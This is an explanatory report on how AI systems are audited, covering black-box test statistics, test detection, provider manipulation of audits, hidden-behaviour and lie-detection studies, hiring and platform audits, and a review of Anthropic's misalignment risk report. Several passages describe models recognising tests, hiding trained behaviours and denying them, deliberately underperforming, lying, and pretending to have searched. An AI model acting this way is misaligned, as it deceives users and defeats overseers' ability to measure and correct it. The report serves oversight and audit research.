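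Song's scheme commits the provider to its hidden instructions, so secretly changing them would invalidate the proof. But the current version does not cover separate models that screen or summarise the answers. Agents also use tools such as web search, and according to Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), existing zero-knowledge proofs cover only the language model's calculation in a single run. A provider could therefore run the stated model but feed it invented search results.

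Providers also update their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and users' behaviour all change. A published hash shows when the weights have changed, but it changes just as completely after a trivial correction as after the removal of a safeguard, so somebody has to work out what each new version does. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic monitoring of fast-changing parts such as settings, a fresh review after each major release or serious incident, and occasional deep audits of slower-changing matters such as management. A company that updates its filters every day would still make many changes that no human auditor looked at.

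Identifying a model mainly lets an auditor apply test results from one copy to the copy the public uses. It doesn't make the model safe, and the test results may be bad. For example, the small Llama model in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases in one test, and a signed report would have correctly identified it to users as the model answering them.

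## What can testing without internal access show?

An auditor who knows which model is answering can use black-box access to test how it behaves. One harmful reply would refute a claim that the model refuses every harmful request, but a refusal is much weaker evidence for that claim, because the next request might succeed.

### What a clean sample supports

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each request has the same independent chance p of getting a harmful reply, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is:

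`(1 − p)ⁿ`

The auditor then looks for the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper limit. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is very close to 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 requests. At that rate, a million public requests of the same kind would produce about 1,000 failures, but the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

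| Requests, all refused | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The formula is known as the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials, and it also works for subgroups. If only 300 of the auditor's 3,000 requests were in Portuguese, the limit for those requests is 1%, ten times the overall limit.

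Tests with a pass mark leave similar uncertainty. In the Chinese assessment described earlier, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions. A model that refuses 285 out of 300 passes, although its true failure rate could be nearly 8%.

These limits also assume that the auditor judges every reply correctly. If the grader, which is often another AI model, misses half of the harmful replies, the upper limit doubles.

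Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high if users can keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while popular models handle billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict risks at that larger scale from a small test set. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether the model refused. They then used the ten riskiest requests to extrapolate how risky the worst request would be in a much larger set.

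One study used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a company that it needs more safeguards, but too rough to certify that failures are rare. Most of the study's experiments also relied on the probabilities the model gave to particular words, which an auditor with only black-box access can't see. Such an auditor would have to send each request many times, which would cost much more.

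### Do the tests resemble real use?

The 0.1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test. An auditor who sends blunt requests in English learns little about what happens when someone disguises the same request as a scene from a novel.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more realistic method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

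Among problems whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of forbidden content that both methods measured.

It was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

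Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The result is encouraging because anyone who can send these conversations to a model can run the test. But an auditor can learn little from old chats about newer uses, such as agents that edit files and run programs.

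Tests that use realistic requests can still miss rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

### When the product can detect the test

The upper limit also depends on the system treating the auditor like anyone else. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars for years with software that switched on full emissions control only when it detected an official test. Laboratory tests followed a fixed routine with the car on rollers, so the software could look for signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The cars passed these tests but polluted far more on the road.

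In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, published emissions measurements they had made by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the US limit. The company blamed technical problems for over a year before admitting to the software in September 2015.

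Without access to the software, the researchers exposed the high emissions by measuring the cars in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. But their measurements couldn't show the cause, so Volkswagen could still offer innocent explanations. The European Union later added road tests with portable equipment to its approval process for new cars.

Something similar reportedly happened with Meta's Ad Library, which lets outsiders search the advertisements on Meta's platforms. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that appeared. The regulators' searches would have found no scams while scams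 with other keywords stayed online.

An AI model may also recognise a test without anyone at the company intending it to. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ones. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations based on real ones looked much more like ordinary use. These findings make a good result on an obvious test less convincing, though they don't prove that a model behaves better whenever it detects a test.

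### Faking the answers

A provider that knows it is under audit can also change a few answers by hand. Suppose a regulator sends a hiring tool 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and compares the share of each group that the tool accepts. The rules allow a certain gap between the groups, and the tool exceeds it by one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues show that the provider must change at least this many answers to pass:

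`(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group = 0.01 × 200 = 2`

Each changed answer moves one group's acceptance rate by half a percentage point, so changing two is enough. To catch this, the regulator could include applications whose real outcome it already knows, for example because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. But if the provider fails to recognise 80% of these applications, including five would give only about a 2% chance of exposing the change.

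Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which answers the regulator will use:

1. The regulator and the provider agree on a much larger pool of applications, say 2,000.
2. The provider runs the tool on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The regulator picks 400 at random and retrieves those answers with a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which ones it chose.

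The provider can no longer falsify only the answers that matter. To be confident of passing, it has to falsify many more of the 2,000, which makes the regulator's checks more likely to catch it. In simulations with data on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It adds little computation, since retrieving an answer from a small pool takes about a thousandth of a second.

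The protection is weaker if the provider is willing to risk failing. Changing 10 of the 2,000 answers would bring the gap in the whole pool down to the permitted level and give the provider roughly an even chance of passing. This is the same 0.5% of answers as before, so the checks would be no more likely to detect the changes. Detection also remained very unlikely in the hate speech simulation, even with 50 checks, partly because the smaller group made up only about 8% of the pool.

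Letting the company choose the sample is even worse. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can select records that look representative and fair even when its full dataset is neither fair nor compliant. The paper recommends that auditors choose the sample themselves where possible and make it large, because manipulation is harder to hide in a larger sample.

Auditors may also benefit from keeping some of their knowledge secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a dishonest platform that changes as few answers as it can to appear fair. An auditor who has some idea of what the honest answers should look like can sometimes detect the changes, as long as the platform doesn't know what the auditor expects.

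### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try. They can easily miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) or a strange string of characters that defeats its safeguards. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out such inputs.

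An auditor with the model's weights can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input make a harmful reply more likely. Researchers used this method on open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models.

Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative, Casper and colleagues would regard that as stronger evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed replies. They also warn that a poor audit can make people trust a system more than they should.

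Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected their criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Her best reply is that auditors often don't need to invent inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows "how actual people were actually treated" by a system.

O'Neil also has a narrower idea of what an audit is for. If an algorithm treats black patients badly, the auditor's job is to establish that it does and leave engineers to find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to find fixable ones. O'Neil doesn't mind if a system's internal reasoning looks flawed, as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

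A system's record of past outcomes is convincing evidence about decisions it makes thousands of times, such as which patients get extra care, because there are many outcomes to count. It is less convincing about rare disasters. A model has no such record before its release, and even a long record may not include the one conversation in which it would help somebody build a weapon.

O'Neil's method also needs historical data, not just the ability to send requests. The company supplies these data, sometimes because a regulator insists, so the auditor still has to ask whether the company left anything out.

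Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They regard black-box access as necessary, partly because the same tests work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets than deeper access would. But they go too far in saying the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars were also tests of the real product, but the cars' software detected the tests and reduced emissions while they ran.

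Internal access is useful only if auditors have good tools for examining what they find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared such tools on 56 models they had trained to have hidden behaviours. Some flattered users, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

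The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many different pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. No tool that examined the target's internals did as well, and one meant to make the target more honest by altering its activations reduced the success rate to 22.3%. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

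This weakens the case that internal access automatically makes an audit better. But the best black-box tools bypassed the normal chat format, which a company may not let the public do. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of internal access. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough for human teams to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

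### What access, data and computing power are worth

The most direct test of the dispute is *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026), which measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model's internals, sending more queries, or having more computing power.

In their simulations, the auditor trains a small neural network, called a probe, on examples with known answers and uses it to judge new cases. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds numerical scores or word probabilities. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers used larger probes to represent more computing power.

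| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the provider return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries available to the auditor | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
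| What helped most | More queries and computing power | Internal access | Internal access, mostly to one layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing more of the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can see.

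The second task simulated a dishonest provider. When the auditor sent a query, the provider sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction. The probe's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The probe scored about 0.50 when it had only the model's predictions, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised this by an average of 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.69.

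Black-box audits are less limited than the result at the lowest level of access suggests, because the probe evaluated each answer separately, with no trusted answer for comparison. A regulator that had sent the same query earlier as an ordinary customer could check whether the two answers matched.

The fairness and manipulation experiments are also very different from real audits of frontier models. Each classifier took only five numbers as input, learned from synthetic data and had fewer than 900 parameters. The largest probes had more than 100 times as many parameters as the models they were used to audit, whereas an auditor of a frontier model would be using probes far smaller than the model.

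The third task used real language models. The researchers trained probes on replies in which a model either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive the user about a fact it knew. The probes received the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction. The scores have the same meaning as in the manipulation task and are averaged across the models.

| What the probe could see | Replies used for training | Score |
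|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |
| All the layers in the study | 3,000 | 0.99 |

The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit of internal access, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average. A company worried about its secrets might therefore be able to offer an auditor one layer instead of the whole model. But the value of access varied a lot between models. Reading the replies alone gave a score of 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral, which also benefited from deeper layers. A rule based on experiments with one model might require too little access to another.

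The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. In one new setting, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. For probes that used all the layers and the most training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. More training data often made these results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to detect signs of the instruction to lie instead of lying in general.

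These results support O'Neil on fairness, where a black-box auditor with enough queries loses little, and Casper and colleagues on manipulation and lying, where the outputs alone left out useful evidence. But even an auditor with access to the model's internals would be badly overconfident if they relied on the 0.99 score to certify that the model doesn't lie.

Testing a model's behaviour may never fully establish that it lacks an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves, under idealised assumptions, that behavioural tests can show that a model is able to make a distinction, but can't show that it is unable to unless the model cooperates. If a capable model exactly imitates a weaker one, both give the same answers, so no test of those answers can tell them apart.

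Looking inside the model helps only if the auditor's tools can distinguish between the relevant internal states. If a tool gives the same reading for a model that has an ability and one that lacks it, the reading can't rule the ability out. This result shows that models could hide abilities in this way, but not that current models do. If retraining a model fails to bring out an ability, the model may lack it, or the ability may need a kind of training that nobody has tried.

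## What do compliance attestations and audit opinions add?

Most people who rely on a claim about an AI system never see the records or test results behind it. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, may get only a compliance attestation, a signed statement by the provider or its auditor that the provider meets some requirement. The attestation gives the hospital some evidence if the signer checked what the hospital couldn't and would face consequences for being wrong.

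### Who signs and who answers for a mistake

| | Provider's own statement | Management-system certificate | Independent assurance report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The provider | A certification body | An audit firm |
| Criteria | Chosen by the provider or set by law | A published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Named in the report, such as a law or the company's own policy |
| Evidence | Whatever the provider has, usually unseen by readers | Documents, interviews and sampled records about how the company manages AI | Documents, interviews, samples and tests, depending on the level of assurance |
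| Who answers for an error | The provider | The provider for its conduct; the certification body to whoever accredits it | The provider for its claim; the audit firm for its opinion, mainly to its client and professional regulators |

The hypothetical image service could sign a statement that it refuses all harmful requests. The signature would add no evidence that the claim is true, but it would make the company easier to punish if the claim proved false. California, for example, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

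ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, check whether its safeguards work, and fix any that don't. The company must also compare its safeguards with a list in the standard and justify leaving out any on that list. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

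The certificate covers how the company works, not what its product does. The company could keep its certificate even if its image service produced 40 harmful pictures in a day, as long as it had a process for catching such failures and followed it. The certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope, so a company could have the team behind its customer support chatbot certified and leave out the image service.

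### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use the international standard ISAE 3000 for assurance on almost anything except past financial statements, including whether a company has obeyed a law. The standard has two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then state an opinion directly, for example that the company complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and say only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company failed to comply. The standard doesn't set a percentage for either level.

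Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the main ways to gather evidence under the standard. At the image service, an auditor could:

- inspect the content policy and the filter's settings
- watch an engineer check a new version of the filter
- ask staff how they handle failures
- ask the company that hosts the servers to confirm how many requests they received
- rerun the provider's own safety tests

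An auditor giving limited assurance might mostly ask questions and look for unusual figures. Reasonable assurance would normally also require tracing individual requests and rerunning tests. Of the five methods, the hosting company's count is the most likely to reveal that 40 requests are missing from the log.

Neither level of assurance makes weak criteria stronger. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a company followed its own policy even if the policy permitted nearly everything, so the criteria are worth reading before the level of assurance.

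Solarova and colleagues also object that these methods suit systems that change slowly. An accounting control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a platform's recommendation system keeps learning from new data.

### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. Each level adds to the access auditors get at the previous one. The cost figures are rough guesses.

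| Level | Duration | Main access | Reliance on the company's statements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; a few internal documents | Heavy | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the internals; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Moderate: most conclusions rest on direct evidence | $1 million or more |
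| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internal access; the right to examine any system or decision | Low, but a very sophisticated deception could succeed | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure; short-notice inspections | Minimal: the audit assumes that the company may be trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

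At AAL-1, auditors could test the image service with its filter on and off, and would probably notice if the filter worked badly. But they would rely on the provider's account of how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call such a brief engagement an audit.

AAL-2 auditors would rerun some of the provider's tests, read the records of who approved the release, and check that the public was using the model they had examined. They could catch a provider that published only its best results, but they could still miss a second, unfiltered service that nobody had mentioned to them.

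The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes the two highest levels as not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-3 auditors would need to account for the company's computing power well enough to rule out a large undisclosed training run, which is technically difficult. The company would also have to let outsiders examine every relevant decision for years, and someone other than the company would have to pay those outsiders.

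AAL-4 must also work if the company sabotages the monitoring. It would require hardware that reports what it is running, destructive tests on sample chips for tampering, and several audit teams independent of one another. People with physical access to a server have defeated some of today's hardware protections.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Those dates look optimistic, if only because the same group estimated that just a few hundred people worked full-time on specialised safety evaluations of frontier AI.

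### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias by race and sex every year, and to publish a summary of the results.

The main measure is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

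For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found published audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't conclude that the others had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer judges that for itself, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

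Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. Consumer Reports' account of the study, *New Research*, explains that an audit showing bias could help a rejected applicant sue, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to publish nothing. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Published audits may therefore show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's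 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations, so nobody has established how many were real. The comparison also leaves out the much larger group of employers that published nothing.

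Even an audit that follows the rules may reveal little. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published audits, of which 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit containing little or no data about its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

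Missing data made many of the reported ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example above, another 25 applicants hadn't given their sex, and all of them were women. The women's true selection rate would depend on how many of the 25 the tool had selected:

`none selected: 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32`

`all selected: 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52`

Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04, instead of the reported 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group, and when the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

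One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

### Audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large platforms. These audits should be more demanding because the Act calls for "a reasonable level of assurance" (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024).

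These audits do find faults. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports negative opinions on 11% of the duties audited in the first year and 6% in the second. In the second year, 43% of opinions were negative on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. KPMG, an accounting firm, audits TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks. A Commission official said that auditors had examined the platforms "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting problems (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*).

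The audits were least useful where the Commission already suspected a breach. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that in the first year, the accounting firm EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. EY explained that the Commission was investigating and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. The Act lets auditors explain why they couldn't reach an opinion, but Holznagel argues that an open investigation isn't a valid reason.

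The Commission later reached findings on some of the same duties:

| Duty | Auditor's opinion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: give researchers access to public data | None (EY, 2024) | Preliminary finding of a breach, October 2025 |
| TikTok: give researchers access to public data | None (KPMG, 2024) | Preliminary finding of a breach, October 2025 |
| X: keep a public archive of advertisements | Not negative (BDO, 2025) | Breach and fine, December 2025 |

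*EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the Commission called the two companies' procedures for requesting data "burdensome". An auditor could have discovered this by asking a few researchers to apply. KPMG's survey found no negative opinions on researchers' access at any platform in the second year, though KPMG noted that the auditors had done limited testing and that investigations were still open.

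Withheld opinions also make it hard to measure how accurate auditors are. Audit opinions could be checked against the Commission's findings, but auditors often give no opinion on exactly the duties that the Commission investigates.

By contrast, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on duties under investigation. It was also the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and then replaced it with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases, and BDO did so.

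BDO's report, published in late November 2025, gave no negative opinion on any individual duty. Its overall opinion was negative, but KPMG attributes this to the number of open investigations. On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included an advertisement archive missing essential data.

X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and some EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically. When Albert wrote, the Commission had not yet ruled on the risk duties that FTI criticised, so FTI's opinion on those was also unconfirmed. But X was able to replace a critical auditor with one that would predictably say less, which is a serious weakness in the system.

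Auditors that gave opinions sometimes tested the same duty in very different ways. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked that users could change what a platform recommends. EY said it compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings, while for Facebook and Instagram it reported checking that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence about whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the year.

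Solarova and colleagues found that, across the duties they studied, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones on thin evidence. If this pattern holds generally, auditors who look harder give their clients worse results. The comparison covers only four reports, and the researchers couldn't see the confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough tests.

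### Who chooses the criteria

Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's parent company, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. According to Holznagel, EY used the text of the Act as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where the text was vague. For example, Meta defined handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours. An auditor that accepts such definitions is checking whether the company follows its own rules.

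The scope of an audit can also be narrower than readers expect. EY's report on YouTube covered rules about recommendation systems, but EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. Someone who reads only the word "positive" could easily think that the auditor had given assurance on the algorithm itself.

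Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and explain their reading. Auditors would then disagree, but regulators could at least see the disagreements and settle them. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. To check compliance with the ban on targeting minors with personalised advertisements, for instance, an auditor could create accounts for imaginary teenagers and adults with the same interests and compare the advertisements they receive. Such tests would show what the system does, though they would have the usual limits of black-box access.

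Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to set their own measures instead of accepting the company's. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. A company then couldn't improve its result by withholding the worst documents.

### Who pays

AI companies also choose and pay many of the people who evaluate them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, said that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Even evaluators that charge nothing have this problem, because they need access from the company to do their work.

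Under California's new independence rules, a company can still replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

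Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend any one payment arrangement because there is little evidence about which works.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment would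 be enough without random assignment and repeat checks. Checking an AI company's safeguards is also much harder to standardise than measuring pollution.

Personal ties can threaten an evaluator's independence, as money can. Anthropic's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies would give them far better access, but they might also make friends there. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

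Compulsory audits bring a different risk. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. New York's random scores are an extreme example.

In the worst case, an auditor signs a report without doing the work. In May 2024 the SEC fined the accounting firm BF Borgers $12 million and its owner $2 million over audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC found that staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. Investors could not tell this from the signed reports. Detecting it required access to the audit files, and the non-profit overseer of AI auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would need the power to inspect such files.

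## What has inspection inside companies found?

Inspectors inside an AI company can read the evidence behind its signed statements. In 2026, inspectors found weaknesses that public documents had not shown, but the companies decided much of what the inspectors could examine and publish. The best-documented cases all involve METR, the non-profit evaluation group whose employee tested Anthropic's monitoring in March.

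### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the risks of its models. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues from eight claims that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. They include that the models probably can't do much in secret, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and similar safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. For a model that is severely misaligned in every setting without anyone knowing, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

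Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" because they relied on that document alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

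Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its July models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the available methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could have reached the same low-risk verdict while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter when judging a more capable model, because good monitoring might still work on it, but the protection that came from limited capabilities would be gone.

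An obvious weakness of the review is that Anthropic wrote the only document the reviewers used. They could see what the company had cut from the public version, but not what it had left out of both versions.

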